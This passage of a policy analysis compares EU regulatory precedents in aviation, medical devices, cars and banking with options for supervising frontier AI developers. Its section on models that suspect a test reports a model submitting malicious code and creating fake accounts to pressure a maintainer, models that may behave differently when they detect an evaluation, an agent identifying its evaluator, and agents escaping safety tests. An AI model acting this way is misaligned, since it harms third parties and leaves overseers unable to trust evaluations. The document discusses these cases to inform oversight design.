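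Commissioning repeat tests may work better for AI than it does for pesticides. Repeating a long animal study is slow and expensive, but another team can often repeat an AI evaluation in days if it has the same model, tools and instructions. The Commission could ask the independent experts it can already appoint to repeat a few randomly chosen tests from every major release. It would not need to wait for a public controversy, as it does under the food rules. Developers would have to keep a copy of each version they tested so that others could repeat the tests exactly.

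### The missing endpoint

All these methods work best when people agree on what counts as a good result. Before a drug trial starts, the company chooses an endpoint, such as how long patients live, and the regulator can say whether the endpoint is acceptable. Most AI evaluations have no agreed equivalent. A model might answer 80% of a set of difficult virology questions correctly, but specialists could still disagree about whether the model would help someone make a weapon.

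Even an accepted endpoint can be a poor guide to whether a drug helps patients. All the main studies behind the 26 conditionally approved cancer drugs used a substitute measure, usually the share of patients whose tumours shrank. Doctors can measure this sooner than survival, but a drug that shrinks tumours does not always help patients live longer. Later trials can reveal the mistake. An AI test score is also a substitute, in this case for whether a system is safe, but it might take a catastrophe to reveal that the score was misleading.

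The AI Now Institute concludes that FDA-style approval suits finished applications better than the general-purpose models they are built on. A hospital can compare an AI system's reading of a scan with the patient's eventual diagnosis, but the institute doubts that anyone could identify all the possible harms of a general-purpose model in advance. This is a good argument against asking a regulator to certify that a model is safe in every respect. It is a weaker argument against examining a model only for a few severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control, because the regulator would not need a complete list of harms.

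Even this narrower examination would need a standard. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad requirements, such as keeping the risk of serious harm low, and adding specific rules as knowledge improves, on the grounds that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed instructions for it. EMA's rounds of questions, in which the developer proposes an endpoint and defends it before testing starts, show how this could work. But broad requirements are harder to enforce than specific ones and give a well-resourced company more room to argue, so officials would need to know enough to recognise a bad answer.

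Repeating a test does not ensure its validity either. Models sometimes behave differently when they are being tested, so two independent teams may get the same reassuring result and both be wrong. Medicines regulators have no method for this problem, so an AI regulator would have to compare test results with records of how the model behaves in ordinary use and with its internal workings during the test.

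## Checks delegated to manufacturers and private certifiers: aircraft, implants and cars

A regulator that cannot examine everything itself can delegate some of the checking, and EU law does this on a large scale. Aircraft manufacturers' own engineers verify most of a new design, private companies certify medical devices, and carmakers choose which country's authority approves their cars. Proposals to license private evaluators would extend this approach to frontier AI.

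Delegation has generally worked in aviation, where EASA can re-examine any part of a design and employs people with the expertise to do so. It failed with the Boeing 737 MAX, PIP's breast implants and Volkswagen's diesel cars. The ordinary approval process missed the fault in all three cases. The checkers mostly saw what the manufacturer chose to show them, and the authorities that had delegated the checks did not re-examine the products until the harm was well under way.

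### How EASA certifies an aircraft

EASA's *Aircraft certification* describes four steps. First, the company presents its design, and the safety and environmental rules in force on the day it applies become the "certification basis", the list of requirements that the design must meet. EASA can add special conditions for features the rules did not foresee. Second, the company proposes how it will demonstrate compliance with each requirement, for example by analysis, simulation or flight test, and EASA has to accept the plan. Third, the company carries out the demonstration, which is the longest step. For a large aircraft, it normally has five years to complete the project. Fourth, EASA issues the certificate if the results satisfy it.

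Most of the checking happens inside the company. EASA approves manufacturers as "design organisations", and its *21.A.231 Scope* lists what they must have. One group of engineers must independently verify the evidence of compliance, and another independent function must monitor whether the company's whole system of checks works.

"Independent" has a limited meaning here. CAA's *AMC 21.A.239(b) Design assurance system*, British guidance on an earlier version of the same rule, bars engineers from verifying evidence they created, but allows them to work with the people who created it. They also all work for the same company, which has a commercial interest in getting the aircraft on sale.

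EASA chooses which evidence it examines. In *Embodiment of level of involvement requirements into Part-21* (2016), the agency acknowledged that no aviation authority checks everything. EASA automatically accepts documents from approved design organisations unless it selects them for examination. At the time, the rules gave staff no criteria for choosing, and the agency warned that their choices could be subjective and inconsistent. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/897* (2019) added criteria.

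EASA staff now consider how novel, complex and critical a part of the design is, and how well the company has performed before. They use this to assign a risk class from 1 to 4 (EASA, 2024). In flight testing, EASA's crew takes no part in class 1 work, flies a few of the tests in class 2 and flies many in class 4. Whatever the class, EASA can also ask to see any other evidence of compliance. The company makes the first proposal about how closely EASA should look, which is a weakness because a company that plays down a novelty may reduce the scrutiny it gets.

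Airline travel has become very safe under this system. That is good evidence that delegation can work, although pilot training, maintenance and thorough accident investigations also contributed.

EASA relies on foreign regulators too. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies Boeing's aircraft, and EASA then "validates" the result under an agreement between the EU and the United States. The FAA likewise validates EASA's certification of Airbus aircraft. This avoids much duplicate work, but it means EASA relies on the FAA, which relies on Boeing.

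### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft Boeing designed in the 1960s. Its larger engines changed how it handled when the nose was high, so Boeing added a software function called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS took its readings from a single sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight and an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The pilots could not regain control, and 346 people died.

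The FAA had authorised a unit of Boeing employees to approve work on its behalf. By November 2016 this unit was responsible for 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans, according to the US Transportation Department's inspector general. During development, Boeing had extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail much further. An international panel that included EASA concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently.

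EASA had validated the aircraft in 2017. According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), nobody had adequately told the agency that MCAS was a novel or critical function. AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021) adds that EASA had become less and less involved in FAA-approved projects under arrangements dating from May 2011. A second regulator adds little protection if it relies on the same incomplete information as the first.

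On 12 March 2019, two days after the Ethiopian crash, EASA suspended all flights of the affected models. The FAA followed a day later. According to Wings Magazine, EASA then set four conditions for the aircraft's return: investigators had to understand the two accidents well enough, EASA had to approve Boeing's design changes and make them mandatory, EASA had to complete its own wider review of the design, and crews had to be adequately trained.

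The review took more than 20 months and covered the whole flight control system. EASA engineers audited Boeing and Collins Aerospace, which supplied the flight control computer. EASA pilots flew failure scenarios in simulators and found that one emergency procedure gave crews too much to do. The review also found that damage to one bundle of wires could move the tail without a command from the pilots. EASA noted that the original certification should have eliminated this risk under the wiring rules that already applied.

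The FAA approved the modified aircraft in November 2020. EASA issued its own directive, *AD 2021-0039* (2021), in January 2021 instead of adopting the FAA's. Airlines had to install new software, separate the wires, retrain their pilots and fly each aircraft without passengers before returning it to service. Boeing also agreed to improve the sensor system's reliability later. But EASA's review was not wholly independent. For one failure scenario, it relied partly on other authorities' tests because the pandemic had limited its access to Boeing's simulator.

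EASA could do such a review because it already had test pilots and certification engineers, and Boeing could not put the aircraft back into European service without EASA's consent. EASA's director, Patrick Ky, said afterwards that the agency would make its own assessment of American aircraft and look more closely at safety-critical systems. He warned that this would delay certification, according to Travel Weekly.

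The AI Office's closest equivalent to a foreign aviation regulator is a government testing institute in Britain or the United States. Using such an institute's results would save scarce staff time, but the Office would need the full test records and a complete list of the developer's changes since its last model. A summary that left out a new capability would mislead the Office as easily as it had misled the institute.

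### The PIP breast implants

For most medical devices, the EU has no equivalent of EMA. Manufacturers of riskier devices need a certificate from a notified body, which is usually a private company that a member state has designated. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. This arrangement is the closest European precedent for Hadfield and Clark's plan, in which AI companies would choose among licensed private regulators.

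Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold silicone breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, examined PIP's design file and quality system. The file described medical-grade silicone, but PIP filled many of the implants with a cheaper industrial gel. French surgeons reported that unusually many PIP implants were rupturing. In March 2010, inspectors from the French medicines and devices agency visited the factory and discovered the fraud. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later admitted to police that he had told staff to hide the truth from TÜV. A French court sentenced him to four years in prison.

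TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined PIP's business records or asked for tests of the implants. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that the company was buying too little of the approved silicone.

The German court asked the EU's Court of Justice what a notified body had to do. In the Schmitt judgment of February 2017, the Court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all necessary steps to find out whether the certificate could remain valid. The Court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left the conditions for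 claiming damages to national law.

This rule gave a certifier little reason to look for problems. It had to investigate only once it had evidence, and announced visits to a dishonest company were unlikely to produce any. German courts rejected Schmitt's claim against TÜV Rheinland, but in 2021 a Paris appeal court found the certifier negligent in a case that other women had brought.

A public regulator, the FDA, had found problems at PIP's factory in France in 2000, when the company wanted to sell saline-filled implants in the United States. FDA inspectors recorded at least 11 departures from good manufacturing practice, and the agency sent PIP a warning letter. The inspection concerned a different product and did not uncover the silicone fraud, but the letter should have made anyone who read it more suspicious of the company.

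### Stricter rules and too few certifiers

The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices addressed most of these failures. Notified bodies must now visit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years, test samples of the devices, and rotate their auditors. Before a country designates a notified body, experts from the Commission and other member states assess it jointly. For the riskiest implants, a panel of outside experts can review the notified body's opinion of the clinical evidence.

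But every notified body had to qualify again, and many small ones did not try or took years. When the rules took effect in May 2021, after a year's delay, only about 20 notified bodies had qualified, down from more than 50 under the old system. By October 2022, notified bodies had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates, according to the Commission. More than 20,000 old certificates were due to expire by May 2024.

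Doctors and manufacturers warned that hospitals would lose safe products, particularly specialised ones that sold in small numbers. In March 2023 the Parliament and the Council postponed the deadlines to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the others. Some devices could therefore stay on sale under the old certificates for more than a decade after the new law was adopted. The delay avoided immediate shortages but postponed much of the protection legislators had promised patients after PIP.

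A licensing scheme for AI evaluators could have the same difficulty. Strict requirements on skill and independence would exclude many existing testing organisations, which are small and often depend on developers for access or income. Frontier AI has far fewer products to assess than medicine does, but developers would not wait years for a certificate. A government would therefore need enough approved evaluators before it made their tests compulsory, and public testers to cover any shortfall.

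### Cars that recognised the test

A carmaker that wants to sell a new model in the EU needs "type approval" from one member state's authority, and that approval is then valid in every member state. The carmaker chooses the country and pays a "technical service", often a private company, to run or witness the tests. Until 2017, the emissions test took place only in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers and followed a fixed pattern of speeds for about 20 minutes.

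Volkswagen wrote software that detected when a car was being tested, from signs such as its speed and the position of the steering wheel. The car used its full emissions controls during a test but weakened them on the road, where its emissions of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, rose to many times the legal limit. The company had installed the software in about 11 million cars worldwide, including some 8.5 million in Europe. The US Environmental Protection Agency made this public in September 2015, after researchers at West Virginia University had measured emissions from cars on American roads.

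European officials already had similar measurements. The Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), had fitted portable measuring equipment to cars and driven them in normal traffic. In 2011 it reported that diesel cars typically emitted two to four times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides over an entire test route. A 2013 JRC report mentioned that a car's electronics could detect the start of a laboratory test.

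A European Parliament committee of inquiry examined in 2016 and 2017 why nobody had acted. One reason was that officials knew the laboratory test was old and undemanding, so low emissions in the laboratory and high emissions on the road did not necessarily mean that a company had cheated. The Commission concentrated on developing a new road test, which took years. The committee found that neither the Commission nor the national authorities had searched for illegal software, although EU law had banned it.

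The law also discouraged action. Emissions limits applied to the laboratory test, so high emissions on the road were not an offence in themselves. The ban on software that weakened emissions controls had an exception for protecting the engine, which carmakers interpreted broadly. In practice, only the authority that had approved a car could withdraw its approval, and the countries with the most expertise also had the largest car industries to protect. The Commission could take a member state to court, but it could not officially test a car, recall it or fine its manufacturer.

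Regulation (EU) 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020, gave the Commission all three powers. The Commission can fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 for each car that does not comply with the rules, and it reviews the work of national approval authorities. Member states must check at least one car already on the market for every 40,000 they register each year. Separate rules had introduced road tests for new models in September 2017. Carmakers still choose the authority that approves their cars, so the reform depends on whether the Commission and other countries are willing to check that authority's work.

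The AI Act gave the Commission comparable powers over models from the beginning, whereas it gained its powers over cars only after a scandal. But the JRC's experience suggests that formal powers are not enough. Its scientists had found the discrepancy, and nobody had a duty to explain it. The AI Office could set a rule in advance that a large difference between a model's test results and its behaviour in use requires a formal inquiry, even if there are innocent explanations.

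### AI models that suspect a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise a test, but an AI model can learn to recognise one without anyone intending it. Models learn from enormous amounts of text, some of it about AI testing, and their output during an evaluation sometimes includes comments that the situation looks artificial.

This can become complicated. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer (AISI, 2026). No harm resulted.

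AISI's researchers then studied the model in simulated versions of the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

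Volkswagen's cars polluted less when their software detected a test, whereas Mythos 5 behaved badly while concluding that it was in one. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault, though evaluators may be tempted to dismiss it because the model had concluded that nothing was real. That recommendation seems right, since Mythos 5 had been wrong about its surroundings in the original incident.

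The opposite error, in which a model behaves well only because it suspects a test, is closer to the diesel case and harder to rule out. In April 2026 AISI reported that two Anthropic models had not spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but that it could not rule out that they had behaved differently because they were aware of the evaluation. Anthropic later ran two newer models through a replica of the Mythos 5 scenario. They took harmful actions substantially less often, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. Since it was in fact simulated, Anthropic was cautious about what the results meant for the real world. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or greater awareness of being tested.

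Evaluators can make tests more realistic. In November 2025 AISI described a system that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. The system greatly reduced how often models considered that they might be in a test. AISI also ran it with tasks based on its staff's real coding work, to learn which details revealed that the tests were tests.

But realism is hard to maintain against a capable model. In another AISI experiment, which AISI summarised in April 2026, an AI agent in a closed test environment identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it, despite AISI's initial precautions.

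Emissions rules for cars dealt with the same problem by moving part of the test onto the road. For AI, this would mean examining how a model behaves with real users, which is harder than measuring exhaust gas because the records contain private conversations and business secrets. A regulator could choose a random sample of records and have the developer remove personal details, or send inspectors to read the records on the developer's premises. Neither method would detect a danger that appears only in rare circumstances, so the Office would still need laboratory tests for the most serious risks.

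### When delegated checks can be trusted

| Case | Who did the checking | Who chose and paid them | What exposed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing employees acting for the FAA; EASA relied on the FAA | Boeing employed them | Two crashes |
| PIP implants | TÜV Rheinland | PIP | Surgeons' reports and a French government inspection |
| Volkswagen diesels | National authorities and technical services | The carmaker chose the authority and paid the technical service | Road tests by American researchers |

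In all three cases, the checkers depended on the manufacturer for their work. Stein and colleagues note that private auditors do poor work when they have conflicts of interest with the companies they audit, and cite an experiment by Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For other factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were much more accurate, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment made several changes at once, so it is hard to tell how much each one helped.

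Aircraft manufacturers employ their own checkers, and the results are usually good. Independence from the manufacturer probably matters less when a competent regulator can inspect any document and withhold the certificate. This safeguard failed with the Boeing 737 MAX because neither the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) nor the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) looked closely at MCAS, the flight-control software implicated in two fatal crashes. Frontier AI developers can release a model without approval, so it would be safer for the EU's AI Office to choose the private evaluator and set its fee.

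Advance notice also helped PIP, which knew when the inspectors would come, and Volkswagen, which knew exactly what the test would involve. An AI developer might know both the date and the content of a test. The Office could tell a developer which risks it intends to examine but keep the test questions secret and choose the date itself. Private evaluators should have to do the same, because a developer that sees the questions in advance could train its model to pass.

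Delegated checkers also need definite criteria. An aircraft engineer compares a design with a long list of requirements that EASA has accepted. AI evaluators rarely have such a list, and a private evaluator who lacks one can be lenient without breaking any rule. In *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021) reviewed the first draft of the AI Act, under which many providers of high-risk AI systems would assess themselves. They asked legislators to turn vague concepts into verifiable criteria and to strengthen the safeguards on companies' internal checks.

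The most important condition for delegating checks is that a public body can repeat them and act on what it finds. The French devices agency could enter PIP's factory and take its implants off the market, and EASA could ground an aircraft and investigate it. The JRC had the equipment and expertise to measure car emissions, but the Commission lacked the legal power to do much about them. National car authorities had that power but didn't use it. Putting technical capacity and legal power in one institution makes it harder for the people who measure and the people who enforce to leave the problem to each other. The AI Office already has both, at least formally.

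Repeat checks would matter even more if governments supervised private AI regulators by their results, as Hadfield and Clark propose. PIP's certifier looked satisfactory for more than a decade, until the implants' failures became hard to ignore. A private regulator that overlooked a model's dangerous capability could look just as satisfactory.

Stein and colleagues recommend that public testers handle the gravest risks and private evaluators do the routine work. This split could still succeed if the Office also repeated a random sample of the private tests without notice. Its small evaluation unit could perhaps do this for a few leading models, but it would probably need many more staff to supervise a new industry of certifiers as well.

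## Continuous supervision of banks and credit rating agencies

Financial supervisors watch a company for as long as it is in business, whereas a regulator approving an aircraft or an implant learns about one product at one moment. The ECB has a permanent team for every large bank in the euro area, and ESMA, the EU's securities markets agency, has directly supervised credit rating agencies since 2011. Hungary's proposal to place EU experts with AI developers and Amodei's proposal to put evaluators inside labs would bring this kind of supervision to frontier AI.

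Experience in finance supports giving regulators standing access to firms, but access alone has not been enough. The ECB's supervisors mostly understood what was wrong with the banks they watched, yet they were lenient with the riskiest ones. ESMA has fined all three of the largest rating agencies, but in amounts the agencies could easily afford. In Germany, a national regulator sided with Wirecard, a fraudulent payments company, against the journalists exposing it.

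### A permanent team for each bank

The ECB directly supervises a little over 100 banks. Each bank has a joint supervisory team of staff from the ECB and the national authorities of the countries where the bank operates. A coordinator at the ECB leads the team for three to five years and is generally not from the bank's home country, according to the ECB's *Joint Supervisory Teams*. The other members also rotate. The teams are permanent, but they work mainly from their own offices and visit the bank for meetings.

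Every year the team plans its work for the next 12 months and reviews the bank's business model, management, capital and liquidity (its ability to pay what it owes on time). The review ends in a score from 1 to 4, with higher scores meaning greater risk to the bank's survival. The 2025 review covered 105 banks, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB SREP review findings and supervisory priorities for 2026–2028* (2025).

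After the review, the ECB can make a bank hold more capital without proving that the bank broke a rule. Capital is money, mostly from shareholders, that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. In 2025 the median extra requirement was 2.3% of risk-weighted assets (a bank's loans and investments, weighted by risk). Holding more capital is expensive, so banks have a reason to fix their weaknesses before the next review.

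The ECB can set a deadline for a bank to fix a specific fault and charge a penalty for each day the bank is late. It issued 31 such decisions on climate and environmental risks in 2023 and 2024. The vast majority of banks complied early, according to the ECB's report on its supervision in 2025.

Separate teams carry out on-site inspections, which examine one subject in depth, such as a bank's lending or IT security. Members of the permanent team may join them. In 2025 the ECB launched 163 inspections and 77 investigations of the models that banks use to calculate how much capital they need. This on-site work led to almost 63% of the new corrective measures that the ECB recorded that year. Inspectors often go where the permanent team already suspects a problem, so the permanent team deserves some of the credit. But even supervisors who talk to a bank all year evidently learn a lot from a separate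 team's inspection.

### Lenient with the riskiest banks

The European Court of Auditors' *ECB supervision of banks' credit risk needs improvement* (2023) examines how the ECB handled credit risk, the risk that borrowers will not repay. The study covers the 2021 review, including a sample of ten banks with many bad loans, and describes the supervisors' assessments as generally good. But for the riskiest banks, the ECB consistently chose the bottom of the range of capital requirements it had set for each level of risk. It also often failed to take tougher measures when a bank's weaknesses persisted. As a result, a safer bank could face a higher requirement than a riskier one, according to Reuters' *Audit finds holes in ECB's management of bank credit risk* (2023).

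The ECB (2023) replied that more capital is not always the best remedy and that orders to improve a bank's management may work better. It also pointed to a fall in bad loans. Banks held €866 billion of them in early 2017, when the ECB published its guidance on bad loans, and had reduced the total by 48% by the end of 2020. The ECB had given banks with more bad loans more time to reduce them because it feared that moving too fast would harm the economy. The auditors accepted that the ECB's actions had contributed to the decline, along with other factors.

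Both accounts could be right, since steady pressure can improve an industry on average while treating its worst members leniently. In frontier AI the worst developer matters more than the average, because one careless company could cause a catastrophe.

The auditors also found too few supervisors. Nine of the 22 national authorities had not supplied enough staff to the joint teams. The ECB acknowledged that in 2021 it could not staff 10% of its priority investigations in one category and 26% in another, although it spent €577.5 million on supervision that year.

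The ECB also depends on staff who may be close to the banks they supervise. The European Court of Auditors' *Single Supervisory Mechanism* (2016) found that for most of the largest banks, at least 70% of the team came from the bank's home country. Home or host supervisors led most inspections. The ECB could reject a national authority's nominee, but none of the 12 authorities that answered the auditors' questionnaire reported a rejection. At the time, 18 of the 123 coordinators came from the same country as their bank, and the ECB planned to move them.

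The ECB still depends on national authorities for most inspectors and inspection leaders, according to its *Supervisory Manual* (2024). These inspectors know the local language, law and market, but they may also share their government's wish to protect a large local employer. An AI oversight body that borrowed its staff from national authorities would have the same problem.

### ESMA and the rating agencies

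Before the financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the mortgage investments they created, and the agencies gave excellent ratings to many that later collapsed. The EU responded by requiring agencies to register. Since July 2011, ESMA has registered and supervised them directly.

ESMA's *Sanctions and Enforcement* explains how a case proceeds. Supervisors can demand records, interview staff and inspect offices. If they find serious signs of a breach, ESMA appoints an independent investigating officer from its own staff, who re-examines the evidence and hears the company's reply. The Board of Supervisors then decides. This separation gives the company a second opinion from someone who has not been supervising it, and makes it harder for a friendly supervisor to settle a serious case quietly once it has been referred.

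| Year | Agency | Breach | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | DBRS | Weak compliance function and poor record keeping | €30,000 |
| 2019 | Fitch (three companies) | Rated firms despite a shareholder's conflict of interest | €5,132,500 |
| 2021 | Moody's (five companies) | Failures in handling and disclosing shareholders' conflicts of interest | €3,703,000 |
| 2023 | S&P | Published ratings before the securities were announced | €1,110,000 |
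| 2024 | Scope | Weak internal controls and possible conflicts of interest | €2,197,500 |
| 2026 | Moody's Germany | Reported incorrect data to ESMA | €2,145,000 |

These are small sums for the largest agencies. Moody's Germany had revenue of €185–190 million in 2025, according to ESMA's *Decision of the Board of Supervisors* (2026), so its fine was just over 1% of that year's revenue. The fine was roughly 0.03% of the revenue of its American parent, Moody's Corporation, which was about $7 billion in 2024. Scope, a much smaller German agency, paid slightly more than Moody's Germany. ESMA can also withdraw an agency's registration, but its list of enforcement actions since 2014 contains only fines and public notices.

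The 2026 case also shows how long a simple fault can last under continuous supervision. In 2019 ESMA noticed that Moody's had wrongly marked 302 ratings as irrelevant to the official statistics on how well ratings perform. Moody's then found 2,400 more. ESMA found further errors in 2022, referred the case to an investigating officer in December 2024 and imposed the fine in June 2026. The errors distorted data that outsiders could use to judge Moody's, but they did not change any published rating.

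Moody's could not tell ESMA the total number of errors it had made, because its system cancelled and replaced incorrect entries without keeping a record of the changes. A supervisor of AI developers could easily face the same problem, so the law should specify in advance which records developers must keep and for how long.

It is doubtful that supervision has made ratings more accurate. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) studied American corporate bonds before and after a 2010 law that increased the agencies' legal risks. Afterwards the agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, and their downgrades gave investors less information. *Regulating rating agencies* (Jones, Alsakka and colleagues, 2022) found a similar shift towards caution in Europe. The agencies may have been protecting themselves from criticism, although some caution was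 reasonable after the crisis.

ESMA could not have done much directly about the accuracy of ratings, because EU law forbids it to interfere with their content or methods. The rule protects agencies from governments that dislike a downgrade, but it leaves ESMA mostly policing procedures. The AI Office is better placed because it can test a model as well as read the developer's policies. A permanent team that only checked whether a developer had followed its own procedures would give up that advantage.

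### Wirecard and the German supervisor

Wirecard processed card payments and was one of Germany's few large technology successes. In September 2018 it joined the DAX, the index of the country's leading shares. The *Financial Times* had been questioning its accounts for years, and in January 2019 the newspaper reported allegations of forged contracts at Wirecard's Singapore office, after which the share price fell sharply.

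BaFin, the German financial regulator, suspected that short sellers were manipulating the market. In February 2019 it banned new bets against Wirecard's shares for two months, and ESMA gave the ban a favourable opinion. In April BaFin filed a criminal complaint that named two of the newspaper's reporters. In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion, supposedly held in Asian bank accounts, probably did not exist, and it filed for insolvency within days.

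BaFin had some grounds to suspect the short sellers, who had attacked Wirecard before and profited. It also lacked a clear duty to investigate Wirecard's accounts. A private body, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel, examined German companies' accounts first, and BaFin normally stepped in only if it doubted the panel's work or a company refused to cooperate. In February 2019, BaFin asked the panel to examine Wirecard, but the panel had few staff and had not finished when the company collapsed.

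The Commission asked ESMA to review what had gone wrong, and ESMA published its peer review in November 2020. It found that BaFin and the panel had misunderstood each other's roles in cases of suspected fraud, and that neither had monitored the market well enough. It also found weaknesses in BaFin's independence. BaFin reported to the German finance ministry so often and in such detail, sometimes before acting, that the ministry could have influenced its decisions. BaFin also knew too little about which shares its own employees owned.

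The review identified a risk of political influence but did not prove that the ministry had protected Wirecard. Even without an order, officials who saw the company as a German success under attack from foreign speculators had a ready explanation for each new allegation. Germany later abolished the two-stage system and gave BaFin stronger powers to investigate accounts itself.

ESMA's opinion on the ban relied heavily on BaFin's account of the threat, much as EASA had relied on the FAA's account of the 737 MAX. An EU body adds little protection against a national regulator's bias if it sees only the information that regulator sends.

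Europe has few frontier AI companies, so national regulators are likely to form a similar attachment to them. In late 2023 the French government opposed strict rules on general-purpose models while Mistral, a Paris-based developer, was lobbying against them. A French regulator might find it hard to treat Mistral as it would treat an American company. This is a good reason to keep supervision of these models at EU level, and to have someone from another country lead the team that supervises Mistral.

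### What a permanent team would do at an AI developer

Banks and AI developers both face risks that change as they operate. Testing a finished model would miss dangers that arise during development, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents during a test.

In September 2026, leaders and ministers of 21 countries, together with the Commission, called for tighter control of frontier models. They cited AI systems that had escaped safety tests and gained access to outside systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). They asked for mandatory testing before launch and for outside experts to have enough access to assess the risks. Testing before launch is sensible but would not by itself have prevented these escapes, so the experts' access would need to begin during development.

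A permanent team would first look at training runs. It would ask what the developer expected a new model to be able to do, when staff would test unfinished versions, and which results would make them pause. It could then check whether the developer kept to the plan. Developers sometimes have good reasons to change a plan, and a team that was present at the time could judge those reasons better than an official reading a tidy account several months later.

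The second subject would be internal deployment, the company's use of a model before outsiders can buy it. Developers give new models access to company code and computers, partly to speed up research. An unreleased model with broad access inside a company may be more dangerous than a released one that can only answer customers' questions. The team would ask which systems a model can reach, who can stop it and who monitors it.

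Incident logs would show whether the safeguards worked. The team could compare the developer's internal records with its reports to the AI Office, and ask about near misses that the law did not require the developer to report. A team with access to the logs might have learned of the Hugging Face attack well before the public did, provided OpenAI had noticed it.

The AI Office would also need a measure between requesting changes and ordering a model off the market, similar to the ECB's power over banks' capital. If a developer's monitoring was weak, the Office could limit how widely the company used its newest model internally until it fixed the problem. The developer would lose research time every day the limit applied, so it would have a reason to act quickly. The auditors' criticism of the ECB suggests that the Office should set in advance how strict a limit would follow from findings of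 a given seriousness, so that officials could not keep choosing the mildest option for the company with the worst problems.

Close supervision can give officials power that no law has granted them. A developer might treat a supervisor's casual suggestion as an order because it fears the next review. Banks have made similar complaints, and the ECB has now confirmed that departing from one of its guides should not by itself lead to supervisory action, according to PwC Legal's *ECB-SSM redraws the boundary between prudential rules and supervisory expectations*. A team supervising AI developers should have to put its demands in writing and name the legal duty behind each one.

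Staffing would limit all of this. In 2016 the joint teams for the largest banks averaged 43.6 full-time-equivalent staff, more than the AI Office's whole evaluation unit had in July 2026. Teams for the smallest banks averaged 4.8, and the auditors thought some of them were too small. Even a team of eight for each of five developers would require 40 people, not counting staff for inspections or testing.

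### Supervisors who come to sympathise with the firm

People who work with a company every day may start to see its problems as the company does. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked Columbia University finance professor David Beim to study why its supervisors, some of whom worked on site at the banks, had missed so much. His 2009 report described a culture in which staff deferred to the banks and hesitated to raise concerns. AI supervisors could be even more vulnerable to this, because many would admire the developers' work and share their interests.

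Separate inspectors are probably the best protection. They would arrive without notice, examine one subject and leave, so they would have no working relationship to preserve. Their report should go to the head of the AI Office as well as to the permanent team, because the team might explain the findings away. If inspectors kept finding serious faults that the team had not reported, that would suggest the team was missing problems or playing them down.

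Rotation also helps, because a new leader has no past decisions to defend. The ECB's terms of three to five years seem too long for AI, where a team could see many generations of models in that time. Two years might be better, with members leaving at different times so that somebody always remembers what the developer promised. But with such frequent changes, the developer would usually know its own history better than its supervisors did.

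The ECB's record suggests that these measures are not enough. It already had rotating leaders and separate inspectors when the auditors found it too lenient. Some of that leniency was a policy based on fear of economic damage, which rotation would not have changed. It would help more if the AI Office had to publish, after a short delay for security reasons, how many serious findings were overdue at each developer and what the Office had done about them.

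Removing the permanent team would avoid these friendships, but the Office would then depend on the developer's written reports. The developer could still mislead it, as PIP misled its certifier.

### Developers outside the EU

The most serious practical objection to an EU team is that most frontier developers train their models in the United States or China, where EU officials have no right to enter the developers' buildings. The AI Act covers any company that places a model on the EU market and requires foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU, but that representative may know very little about a training run abroad.

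EU financial supervisors oversee some foreign companies through their European subsidiaries. Moody's Corporation, an American company, has to register European subsidiaries if it wants European banks to rely on its ratings under EU rules, so ESMA can inspect and fine those subsidiaries. The ECB likewise forms separate teams for large euro-area subsidiaries of foreign banks. Both arrangements work because the foreign company wants access to the European market. They would work less well for AI, because a developer's European office may only sell access to a model built elsewhere, which leaves supervisors less to examine than a bank subsidiary with its own loans and managers.

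A closer precedent is the EU's joint examination teams, which began operating in January 2026. Under the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, they oversee the technology companies that banks depend on most, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The ECB has contributed 21 experts. A critical provider from outside the EU must set up a subsidiary in the EU if financial firms are to keep using it. Examiners can also visit its sites abroad if the company agrees and the local authorities do not object. However, the examiners can only make recommendations, and it is too early to tell whether the American companies will follow them.

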